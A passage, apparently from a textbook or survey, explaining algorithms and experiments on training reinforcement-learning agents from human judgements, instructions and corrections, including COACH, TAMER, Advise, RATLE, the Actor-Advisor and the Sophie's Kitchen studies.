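For example, suppose the virtual dog can run in four directions and each has a 25% chance of being correct. It runs left, and the trainer does nothing. For the trainer described earlier, who rewards often and rarely punishes, the chance of silence is 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one. The score for left is 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045, and the score for each of the other directions is 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.205. After rescaling, left has a 7% chance of being correct and the others have 31% each, so the dog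 tries another direction next time.

SABL has to be told the trainer's habits. The second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them by alternating between two calculations. It first takes its current guess at the policy and works out which habits would explain the trainer's past responses. It then uses those habits to update the policy, choosing the action in each state with the highest value of

α(number of "good"s − number of "bad"s) + β(number of silences)

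Here α and β are weights the algorithm calculates from the training history. β is positive if this trainer tends to stay silent after correct actions, and negative if silence tends to follow mistakes. If β is zero, the agent picks the action with the highest Δ, as Advise would without any task experience.

Loftin and colleagues also tested the algorithms in a 15 by 15 grid with 48 possible goals and four rules about which obstacles to avoid, giving 192 candidate policies. A judgement on one move could now rule out whole policies, so the agent could learn about squares it had never visited. The table shows the average number of steps the agent took to identify the right policy with each of three kinds of simulated trainer.

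| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assumes balanced feedback | SABL, assumes mostly rewards | SABL, assumes mostly punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

With a balanced trainer, I-SABL learned slightly faster than the agent that assumed the right habits. With the other two trainers, it learned more slowly than that agent but much faster than the agents that assumed the wrong habits. With the punishing trainer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit judgements because it learned to treat silence as approval. However, the simulated trainers followed the same model of feedback that the algorithms assumed, and the right policy was always among the 192 candidates.

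Real trainers can also change their habits partway through a session. In the first volunteer study, 85% of sessions had the same classification in both halves. In another 7%, the trainer began by mostly rewarding and later also punished mistakes. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first, then only some once the dog had improved. The meaning of silence after a correct action therefore changed during training, and neither algorithm models such changes.

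### Judging an action against current behaviour

This participant's feedback depended partly on how good the dog had become. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback *policy-dependent*. Earlier researchers had seen trainers give less feedback over time, as Cobot's users did, but the trainers might have been tired. For stronger evidence, MacGlashan's group looked for a case where trainers would praise or criticize the same action depending on what the agent had done before.

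Paid online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a long way round, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

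The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes, one group saw bad walks, another saw "alright" walks and a third saw good walks. Every participant then saw an alright walk in the final episode, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of that walk.

| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
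| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it when it was not. This is good evidence against methods that assume feedback depends only on the state and the action. However, the experiment compared different people and did not follow one trainer as an agent learned.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent's current policy would do on average:

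A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. MacGlashan and colleagues use three actions to show how the advantage changes as the agent improves. Suppose turning left at the junction has a value of 8, turning right has a value of 4.6, and going straight on, which is a longer detour, has a value of 1.8. The table shows the advantage of each action when the robot nearly always makes the same choice at the junction and acts well everywhere else.

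| Robot's usual choice | Straight on | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Right | −2.8 | 0 | +3.4 |
| Left | −6.2 | −3.4 | 0 |

When feedback follows the advantage, the trainer praises the robot for turning right while it is still going straight on. The trainer stops praising the turn once it is a habit, and criticizes it once the robot has learned to turn left. Animal trainers follow the same pattern when they use shaping. Larger improvements also receive more praise, and the trainer can stop responding when the agent has learned the task.

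Participants' feedback only partly matched the advantage. If they had followed the advantage exactly, the dog that always took the long way round would have received about zero for doing so again, but it received −18.3 on average. Participants seem to have judged the dog partly against its own past behavior and partly against what they wanted it to do.

### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

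In an actor-critic agent, the critic's error δ is an estimate of the advantage of the latest action. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if the trainer's feedback already is an advantage, the agent doesn't need a critic. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback f where δ would be:

w ← w + αf∇log π(a|s)

The vector w holds the policy's parameters. Moving them in the direction of the gradient ∇log π(a|s) makes the action just taken more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves them unchanged.

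Suppose a robot's softmax policy turns left 43% of the time. When the robot turns left, the gradient with respect to the preference for left is 1 minus the probability of turning left, or 0.57. The gradient with respect to the preference for right is −0.57. If the trainer says "good" (f = 1) and α = 0.5, the preference for left rises by 0.285 and the preference for right falls by the same amount. The probability of turning left rises to 57%.

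The convergence argument uses a standard result about policy gradients. The slope of the agent's expected return is a sum over states and actions:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

In this formula, ρ is the expected return and d(s) reflects how often the agent visits each state. The agent can't compute the sum directly, but it samples states and actions by acting. It samples more probable actions more often, so the update divides each sample by π(a|s) to avoid overweighting them. Since ∇π/π equals ∇log π, this gives the COACH update with f = Q(s, a).

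Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) doesn't change the average direction of the policy update. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and a term that is the same for every action, such as V(s), cancels out. A trainer who gives the advantage as feedback therefore improves the agent's policy on average until it reaches a local optimum, given suitably small steps.

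This guarantee depends on the trainer giving exact advantages, which would require seeing the agent's action probabilities. A real trainer can only estimate these by watching what the agent does. The argument also assumes that the trainer's judgements reflect some reward, even if nobody has written it down, because Q and V are defined in terms of future reward. COACH doesn't treat each judgement as a reward, but it still assumes that the trainer wants the agent to maximise something.

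Najar and colleagues predict that multiplying feedback by the gradient would make a settled policy hard to correct, especially if a task reward had led the agent to the wrong policy. If the robot turns right 99% of the time and the trainer says "bad" after a right turn, the gradient for that action's preference is only 0.01. With α = 0.5, the preference falls by 0.005, so the trainer could repeat the criticism many times with little effect. Najar and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their own method adds the feedback to the preference without multiplying it by the gradient.

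### Testing three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in an 8 by 5 grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner without crossing the six squares between them. They simulated three kinds of trainer. The first gave only the task reward, which was +5 at the goal and −1 on the forbidden squares. The second also gave +1 for each correct move, whatever the agent's current policy. The third calculated the exact advantage of each move.

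| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| Fixed judgement of each move | Failed to perform well | Did best | Did nearly as well |
| Advantage over current policy | Struggled for most of training | Did very badly at first | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH was also tested with the other two kinds. When a move always receives the same feedback, the COACH update increases the average immediate feedback. TAMER has the same objective, which helps explain why the two performed similarly.

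When trained on the task reward alone, COACH couldn't credit the earlier moves that led to the goal, because this version applied each signal only to the last move. After the researchers added an eligibility trace, which also gives earlier moves some credit, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

With advantages as feedback, 29% of TAMER runs did not improve in 100 episodes. In the other runs TAMER often recovered, and its median result was close to COACH's after about ten episodes. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a simplified TAMER that adds each new signal to its estimate. Knox and Stone's version instead moves its prediction towards the signal, so the result may not apply to it. The simulated advantages were also exact, unlike any human trainer's feedback.

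### Training a robot with changing standards

The researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder. About 30 times a second, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn either way or stay still. The trainer, one of the researchers, gave feedback using a game controller with buttons worth +1, +4 and −1.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. Three were direct responses to the ball: following it, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was close. The other two combined simpler behaviours. In one, the robot learned to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately learned to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, it went back and forth between them.

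For the last behaviour, the trainer used *lure training*. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then led it to the cylinder with the ball. A single +4 reinforced the whole approach, and the robot could afterwards reach the cylinder without the ball.

This worked because the buttons applied to past actions over different lengths of time. For +1 and −1, an action's share of the credit halved in less than half a second. For +4, it halved in nearly four minutes, so the praise covered everything the robot had done on the way. The trainer could choose whether to judge the latest movement or the whole route. The robot also adjusted its action preferences directly, without the gradient factor that worried Najar and colleagues, so the convergence argument for the basic update doesn't automatically apply to it.

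TAMER learned the three direct responses but not the two combined behaviours. It also sometimes stopped taking an action after the trainer praised it. In one demonstration, the researchers taught the robot to stay still near the ball by pressing the reward button repeatedly in quick succession. They then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but a single reward for doing so made it move forward.

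Praise can make TAMER switch to a different action. Suppose it predicts feedback of 3 for staying still and 2.5 for moving forward. The robot stays still and receives +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls from 3 to 2, so moving forward now has the higher prediction. COACH doesn't have this problem because any positive feedback makes an action more likely. Advise wouldn't have it either, because another "right" always raises Δ. The demonstration is a good argument against treating the size of a reward as a target to predict, but not for interpreting feedback as an advantage rather than a label.

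These results show that the approach can work on a real robot, but not how well it would work for other people. The trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved.

### When old judgements go out of date

The two versions of the policy view conflict when a trainer praises an action that is only good enough for now. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance of turning left or right at the junction. It turns right five times, and the trainer praises it each time because the detour is better than what the robot did yesterday, even though the trainer would still prefer it to turn left.

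With C = 0.8, Advise now has odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of the detour, so it turns left about 0.1% of the time. If it does turn left and the trainer approves, that probability rises only to 0.4%. With α = 0.5, COACH still turns left 17% of the time after the same five judgements. One approved left turn raises this to 32%, and stronger praise would raise it further.

With criticism alone, the two methods differ little. An agent using Advise prefers to turn left after six "wrong"s for the detour, and one using COACH does after seven. COACH also retains the effect of past praise in its preferences, even though that praise described an improvement over a policy the agent no longer follows. Its advantage in this example comes from continuing to try the other turn and from responding strongly when an action it rarely takes earns praise. A smaller learning rate would slow its response to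 every judgement.

Advise uses the evidence more fully when the trainer's labels always refer to the best action. The agent can keep every label while the task stays the same, and old labels reduce the effect of a later mistaken one. But if the trainer raises their standards, early praise for a mediocre action becomes a set of errors that all favor that action. A single value of C can't describe such a trainer, who is unreliable at first and reliable later.

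Reusing advantages is riskier, because a +1 that was correct for an earlier policy may be wrong for the current one. Methods that learn from relative corrections face a similar problem. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes this problem in D-COACH, a separate method despite its name. In D-COACH, the trainer indicates how to adjust an action, and the robot learns to imitate the adjusted version.

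Suppose a robot is steering straight ahead when it should steer 12 degrees to the left. The trainer says "further left", and the robot sets 5 degrees as its target. Later, when it has learned to steer 10 degrees left, training on the old target would pull it back towards 5. D-COACH avoids this by keeping only recent corrections, so it discards much of what the trainer has taught it.

A later version, BD-COACH, learns to predict the trainer's correction from both the state and the robot's action. The old example remains useful because "further left" is still the right correction for steering straight ahead. *CueLearner* also learns a model of relative feedback and uses it to refine the actions the agent proposes, so it can work with deep reinforcement learning methods that learn from stored experience.

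These corrections can safely be stored and reused because each refers to a particular action, which the robot can record. An advantage, however, depends on the agent's whole policy in the state where the trainer gave feedback. To reuse one, the agent would at least have to record its probability of taking each action at that time, and it still wouldn't know what the trainer believed those probabilities were.

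## The view that the person should state the policy

An instruction, unlike an advantage, doesn't go out of date when the agent's behaviour changes. "Turn left" means the same thing whether the robot always turns right or has never seen the junction. Instructions also remove most of the search that a robot needs to learn from judgements.

An instruction can also arrive in time to prevent harm. If a robot is rolling towards a staircase, "stop" can keep it from falling, whereas "bad" only marks its last move as a mistake, and its next move may be worse. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) calls most feedback-based methods unsafe for this reason. The argument is strongest for the first few encounters with a danger, because an agent that has already received many judgements may have learned to avoid that danger.

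Plisnier and colleagues also compared how many messages the two approaches need. Their agent had to cross a 29-by-27 grid divided into rooms with doors one square wide. It chose among five moves, one for each of the four doors and one for the goal. A simulated trainer either told it which move to make next or subtracted 5 from its reward after a wrong move. When each kind of trainer intervened about 1,000 times in 1,000 episodes, instructions improved the agent's returns early on and kept them higher throughout. Punishments made no clear difference at first and only a small one later. In a second test, an agent that received 700 instructions ended up performing slightly better than one that received 10,000 punishments.

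Part of this difference arises because naming one of five equally likely moves conveys 2.3 bits, while ruling one out conveys 0.3. The rest may arise because an agent that obeys instructions soon reaches the goal and can learn from the reward there, while a punished agent still has to find the way. The count of messages also leaves out the trainer's effort. Naming the right door is as easy for a program as rejecting a wrong one, but it may be harder for a person.

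### From a written rule to an action value

A trainer who gives instructions one at a time has to stay and watch. A rule such as "if you are at the junction, turn left" can guide the agent after the trainer leaves, provided the designer has a way to put the rule into the agent.

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) did this with a system called RATLE. The trainer watches the agent and occasionally writes a suggestion in a simple programming language. The agent is a Q-learner that computes its action values with a neural network, and RATLE turns each suggestion into new units in that network.

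Maclin and Shavlik described an earlier version in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994). Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, lecture slides on that version, gives a sample rule from a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east and then north.

A compiler translates terms such as "near" into sensor readings. The system then adds a hidden unit that becomes active when both conditions hold, and connects it to the network's output for "move east". To produce the second move, the network stores this unit's activation from the previous step and uses it to favour "move north".

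The following numbers are invented, but they show how such a unit changes a value. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when their conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The unit's activation is

u = 1 / (1 + e^−(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 6))

This gives 0.88 when both conditions hold, 0.12 when only one does and 0.002 when neither does. If the connection to "move east" has a weight of 2, the rule adds 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 to the value of that action when both conditions hold. An agent that valued moving east at 0.5 and moving north at 1 now values moving east at 2.26, so it goes east.

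Q-learning then updates the new connections like any others. Suppose the target after moving east is only 1, which makes the error −1.26. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of 2 falls by 0.1 × 1.26 × 0.88 = 0.11. If the target keeps falling below the prediction, the rule loses its influence. The weights on the two conditions can also change, so the agent can learn that the rule applies in different situations from those the trainer described.

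In the 1994 experiment, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one set of advice and trained for another 2,000. Agents without advice trained for all 3,000. Nandivada reports these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 38.3 |
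| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice helped. As one would expect, advice on eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number captured, and advice on being surrounded led to the longest survival. The agents reached about the same reward whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. In the 1996 experiments, further advice produced further gains, and RATLE did better than a naive way of using the same advice.

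In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues kept the rules outside the learned function. Their agents played a simulated soccer exercise in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers". An action's value was roughly how long the keepers could expect to keep the ball after taking that action. Whenever a rule's conditions held, the system added 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2.0 if the rule advised against it.

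One rule was to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres. Suppose a player in this position values holding at 9 and passing at 10. The rule adds 2 to the value of holding, making it 11, so the player holds. If experience shows that holding is really worth 9, the learned value can fall to 7, which brings the total back to 9 with the rule still in place.

Players with this rule consistently did better than players without advice, though they did not learn faster. A rule about passing to a teammate in an undefended quarter of the field had a similar effect. A rule to pass only along open lanes helped less, and a warning against passes along the edge gave no consistent benefit. Combinations of rules usually worked less well than single rules, possibly because rules that recommended different actions cancelled each other out.

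The researchers gave the players these rules in a formal language. They tested the translation from English separately, using 500 statements written for a robot soccer competition. Their parser translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and most of the rest mostly correctly. The soccer results therefore show that rules can help a learner, but they don't show that a coach could have given those rules in English.

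### Mixing advice into the choice of action

A bonus of 2.0 can make the agent more likely to choose an action, but it can't rule out the alternatives. To rule them out, the advice has to change the agent's action probabilities directly.

*The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the agent's policy by the advisor's, as Advise does with labels, and rescales the result. Advice of 1 for every action leaves the learned policy unchanged, while advice of 0 for an action prevents the agent from choosing it.

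Suppose a robot on a table is facing the edge. Its learned policy is to drive forward 70% of the time, turn left 20% and turn right 10%. The advisor forbids driving forward.

| Action | Learned policy | Advice | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Right | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

A designer could get the same behaviour by overriding the robot's choice without changing the learning algorithm, but this would violate the assumption in policy-gradient methods that the agent draws its actions from the policy it is learning. In a softmax policy, the update after each action multiplies the return by 1 − p for the preference of the action taken and by −p for the preference of each other action, where p is the policy's probability of the action whose preference is being updated.

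The robot might turn left at the edge but later fall off elsewhere, for a return of −50. If the algorithm uses the learned policy, the preference for driving forward changes in proportion to −50 × −0.7 = +35. The robot becomes more inclined to drive off the edge, although it did not drive forward there. Plisnier and colleagues (2018) found that even PPO, a more robust policy-gradient method, failed to learn properly when directives overrode its choices.

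The Actor-Advisor computes the update from the mixed policy instead. Driving forward then has p = 0, so its preference doesn't change. If the advice leaves only one action, that action has p = 1, and no preference changes. When the advice is neutral, the update is the ordinary policy gradient. Plisnier and colleagues prove these last two cases. For advice that only favours some actions, they rely on experiments, which suggest the agent still finds a good policy.

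They tested the method on a simulated robot that earned +100 for docking with a charger in the middle of a table and −50 for falling off. One rule made the robot turn whenever it faced a nearby edge, and another made it turn to the correct angle when it was close to the charger. The agent that learned from the mixed policy outperformed one that followed the same rules but computed its updates from the learned policy alone. An agent without advice learned slowly.

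This protection lasts only while the advisor is present. Forbidding the move doesn't teach the robot that driving forward is dangerous, so its own policy may still favour driving forward at the edge. If someone removed the rule after training, they could not assume that the robot had learned to turn by itself.

### Correcting the last action

*Corrective feedback* comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it gives the agent more to work with than "wrong".

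According to Najar and Chetouani, researchers have mainly used corrections to improve what robots learned from demonstrations. In one system, the trainer selects part of a recorded performance and applies a numerical operation to it, for instance to slow the robot on a bend. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar turned this idea into a method that needs no demonstrations. Their method, COACH ("Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), is unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm of the same name. D-COACH and BD-COACH are later versions of the corrective method.

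Corrections are most useful when actions are quantities. Suppose a robot has 63 possible steering angles and only one is correct. If the trainer says only "wrong", the robot needs 32 tries on average. If the trainer says "further left" or "further right", the robot can start with the middle angle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes at most six tries. A method that adjusts the angle by a fixed amount would take longer. The trainer needs to know whether the robot's angle is too far left or too far right. A correction has no obvious meaning when the actions have no order, such as picking up a cup and opening a door.

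### People who instruct and people who judge

Simulated trainers can't show whether people are good at giving instructions. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. Each student trained one agent in Mountain Car after the researchers had explained the best way to reach the top.

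Ten students judged the agent's last action with a "yes", which added 1 to its reward, or a "no", which subtracted 1. The other ten told it to accelerate left or right next, and it took that action. Both groups used two keys, could press neither, and had about half a second to respond at each step. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they were tired of helping.

The students who gave instructions were almost twice as accurate, measured against the known best policy. They advised the agent on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037) and used almost twice the share of their opportunities (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues also report that these students were willing to help for longer. Even so, most students in both groups were happy with how much time they had spent.

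The difference in accuracy is large, but it comes from a small experiment. Across both groups, students gave advice on only 9.15 steps on average, or fewer than 200 messages in total. Because of the small sample, Bignold and colleagues treated p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, which is exactly the p-value of their finding that students who gave instructions thought the agent followed advice better. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and number of steps would still be significant, but that finding and the difference in the share of opportunities would not.

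The task may also have favoured instructions. The car usually needs to keep accelerating in the same direction for several steps, so "left" is often still correct if it arrives one step late. But a late "yes" may be credited to the wrong action, because an untrained agent changes its actions almost at random. Bignold and colleagues suggest that this delay is one reason for the gap. Spreading each judgement over several earlier actions, as Knox and Stone did in the same task, might have narrowed the gap.

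All the students knew the solution, so the experiment doesn't cover trainers who can recognise good behaviour but can't say how to produce it. Before training, the students who were going to judge reported a better understanding of the task (p = 0.054), which may mean judging is easier to grasp at first. The difference disappeared by the end.

The researchers did not compare how well the agents learned. They cite Griffith and colleagues for the claim that instructions lead to faster learning, but the algorithm in that work, Advise, learns from "right" and "wrong" labels, so Griffith and colleagues were comparing two ways of using judgements.

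### The effort of writing rules

The students needed only two keys because they were choosing the next action. A rule takes more thought, but it can replace many of these choices. Bignold and colleagues divided Mountain Car into 400 states (20 positions by 20 speeds). The rule "Accelerate in the direction you are moving" covers nearly all of them.

The same group tested this advantage in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Agents that received rules performed as well as agents that received and remembered advice for individual states, with far fewer interactions. This is good evidence that rules reduce the number of interactions, but they may not reduce the trainer's work. The researchers expected rules to need more time and thought, and they did not measure how long people would take to write them.

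### When the advice is wrong

A wrong rule does more damage than a wrong instruction for a single step because it repeats the mistake wherever it applies. RATLE and Kuhlmann's system deal with this by letting experience outweigh the rule. The rule-based agents in the 2021 study instead follow retained advice less often over time.

Neither solution works for orders that the agent must always obey. Plisnier and colleagues (2018) show what an agent can still do in that case, using an example in which it first chooses between a reward of 1 and a door to a second room. In that room, one action earns 10 and the other loses 10, and the trainer mistakenly forces the agent to take the losing action.

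Q-learning values the door at 10, because its update uses the best action in the next state even if the agent never gets to take it. As a result, the agent keeps going through the door and losing 10. SARSA and policy-gradient methods learn from what actually happens, so they value the door at −10, and the agent takes the reward of 1. The agent can't disobey the order, but it learns to avoid the room where the order applies.

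Wrong advice can still mislead an agent that is free to ignore it. Suppose the advisor gives the wrong action a probability of 0.99. A value-based agent that explores at random one time in a thousand still takes that action about 9% of the time after learning, because multiplying its policy by the advisor's magnifies the small chance it gives the action. A policy-gradient agent can reduce that chance to almost nothing. But if it starts with no preference between two actions, it will try the right one only 1% of the time at first, so it may take a long time to discover the advisor's mistake.

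A weaker form of advice avoids this. In another Actor-Advisor experiment, an agent learned to cross a set of rooms with advice from a policy trained before two of the doors moved. Plisnier and colleagues added 1 to each of the old policy's probabilities, so the advice could never favour one action over another by more than 2 to 1. The advised agent learned much faster than one that started from scratch, while an agent that continued with the old policy had great difficulty adjusting.

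The same limit would make the advice useless for safety, because the robot would still be free to drive forward at the table edge. A designer therefore has to decide which instructions are reliable enough that the robot must follow them, and a trainer's confident tone is poor evidence that an instruction is reliable.

### Knowing where an instruction applies

Kuhlmann's rules included explicit conditions, and the researchers gave the players a full view of the field so that the system could always check those conditions accurately. People often leave such conditions out of their advice. A trainer who says "go around it" expects the listener to know what "it" is and when the advice stops applying.

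In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) trained a network to connect such remarks to situations. They used 1,935 examples from *Frogger*, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. Each example paired a game screen and an action with a person's explanation of why the action made sense. One network learned to write advice for new screens, as an image-captioning program would, and a second used the screen and the advice to score each action. The agent combined these scores with its own and gave the advice less weight over time. After about 6,000 episodes, it relied on its own experience alone.

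The advised agent quickly learned a reasonable policy, while an agent without advice struggled for the first 3,000 episodes. When the only rewards were +400 for reaching the goal and −20 for dying, the agent without advice learned to stand still. The agent without advice had received no human data, so the comparison shows that the examples helped, but not how much the words added to the recorded actions.

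Language models have since made the translation step much easier, because they can interpret ordinary sentences without a parser built for one game. Agents built on them can take instructions and critiques in conversation, and developers train some models on written principles. But an instruction can be incomplete even if the model understands it perfectly. "Keep away from the edge" doesn't specify what a robot should do if someone moves its charger there, and the trainer may not have considered that case.

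## What people mean when they reward and punish

Judgements can be as incomplete as instructions. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parents who hand a toddler candy for using the toilet. The child could treat the candy as a reward and use the toilet to get as much of it as possible, or could take it as a message that using the toilet was right and is what the parents want. Researchers have watched how trainers teach to try to find out whether they mean their feedback as a reward or a message.

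### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a character in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie stood between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. The task was to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

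Sophie was a Q-learner with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. According to Thomaz's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, which covers the same experiment, the game itself gave −0.04 for every step short of the goal and −1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven. Trainers could add a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to make the reward about that object. The learning algorithm treated both kinds of reward the same; the object option was there only to show the researchers what people were trying to communicate.

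The researchers told participants that they could not tell Sophie what to do, but most tried anyway. While Sophie was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray on it. Sophie had done nothing useful with either object, so the researchers concluded that these people meant "pick that up next". For eight participants, fewer than half of their object rewards were for the object Sophie had last used.

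Q-learning applies a reward of this kind to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf and the trainer gives the bowl +1. If all values start at zero and we ignore the small step penalty, the value of turning towards the shelf rises to 0.3. Sophie becomes more likely to turn that way again but learns nothing about picking up the bowl.

TAMER has the same difficulty, as with the dog that stares at a cupcake. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a redesign of TAMER that also accepts feedback on what the robot is about to do, so that a robot could learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one.

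The interface may have made anticipatory rewards look more common than they usually are. Clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it, and participants had no other way to direct Sophie. Trainers with only two keys might give anticipatory rewards less often.

Participants also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was getting little right. Some said they thought the agent would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing because Sophie showed no immediate reaction. If some of the praise was encouragement, it was weak evidence that the preceding action was right. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) hypothesise in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* that a robot's cute appearance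 strengthens the bias toward praise.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77 for the whole session. The researchers had expected feedback to decline, because Cobot's users had lost interest over time. Participants said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping. Many said Sophie improved in sudden stages. Q-learners look this way from outside because their progress often shows only when they start again after a failure. Participants also stopped giving object rewards, which they said "did not seem to be working".

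All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task, so treating human feedback as reward was workable here, even though the algorithm misinterpreted part of it.

### Adding guidance and an undo response

Thomaz next gave trainers a dedicated way to direct Sophie's attention, which is guidance in the narrow sense. If the trainer right-clicked an object before Sophie's next action, the agent tried to choose an action that involved it.

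An expert trained 20 agents with and without guidance under a strict protocol, and non-experts then did the same more freely. In both tests, guidance reduced failed attempts and led to the first success sooner. Sophie also needed fewer actions and spent less time in irrelevant states.

In another version, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before choosing one. This led people to time their guidance better, giving more when the agent had many options and less when it had few.

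Thomaz also reconsidered what criticism means. Praise means that the agent's last action was right, but criticism may mean both that the action was wrong and that the agent should now try to correct it. The modified Sophie updated its action values as usual, but if the last reward was below −0.25, it also reversed its last action where possible. For instance, it would put down an object it had just picked up or turn back the way it came, but it could not take eggs out of the bowl.

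Thomaz tested this online with 97 people who were not experts. The table shows the averages per training session.

| Measure | Standard Sophie | Sophie with undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | 40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Total actions | 256 | 224 | 12% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% |

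The fall in total actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095, one-sided), but the other differences are statistically significant. The undo response helped, though that does not prove trainers meant "go back". An agent that retreats after any penalty stays close to states where nothing terrible has happened, so it might also do better when a program gives the penalties.

### A dog that could profit from walking in circles

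Sophie's trainers were evidently trying to communicate, but they may also have hoped that Sophie would work for praise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task in which these two interpretations of the feedback lead to different behaviour.

A cartoon dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four squares are garden. The trainer wants the dog to reach the house without leaving the path, which takes two moves up and then two moves right.

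Suppose the trainer praises every correct move and scolds every wrong one. The dog can walk up twice and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. It gets three praises on the path, two scoldings in the garden and another praise for leaving the garden, so each lap yields a net positive reward. Ho and colleagues call this a *positive cycle*.

If praise is worth +0.5, a scolding −0.5 and γ = 0.9, walking straight home is worth

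0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 1.72

The first lap of the circle is worth 0.958. Each later lap is worth the same amount discounted by another six steps, so circling for ever is worth

0.958 / (1 − 0.9⁶) = 2.04

A dog that maximises total praise would therefore circle rather than go home, while one that takes each "good" to mean "that was the right move" would go home, because the trainer has marked the correct move on every square of the path. A myopic dog, which considers only immediate praise, would have no reason to circle.

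In the first experiment, 39 online workers each judged 24 different dogs, each of which made one move. They used a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Each worker's judgements of the six moves in the circle summed to +1.20 on average, and the sum was positive for 36 of the 39 workers.

Most participants thought dogs care about future praise. When asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, 35 of the 39 said yes. On that view, their feedback gave the dog a reason to keep circling.

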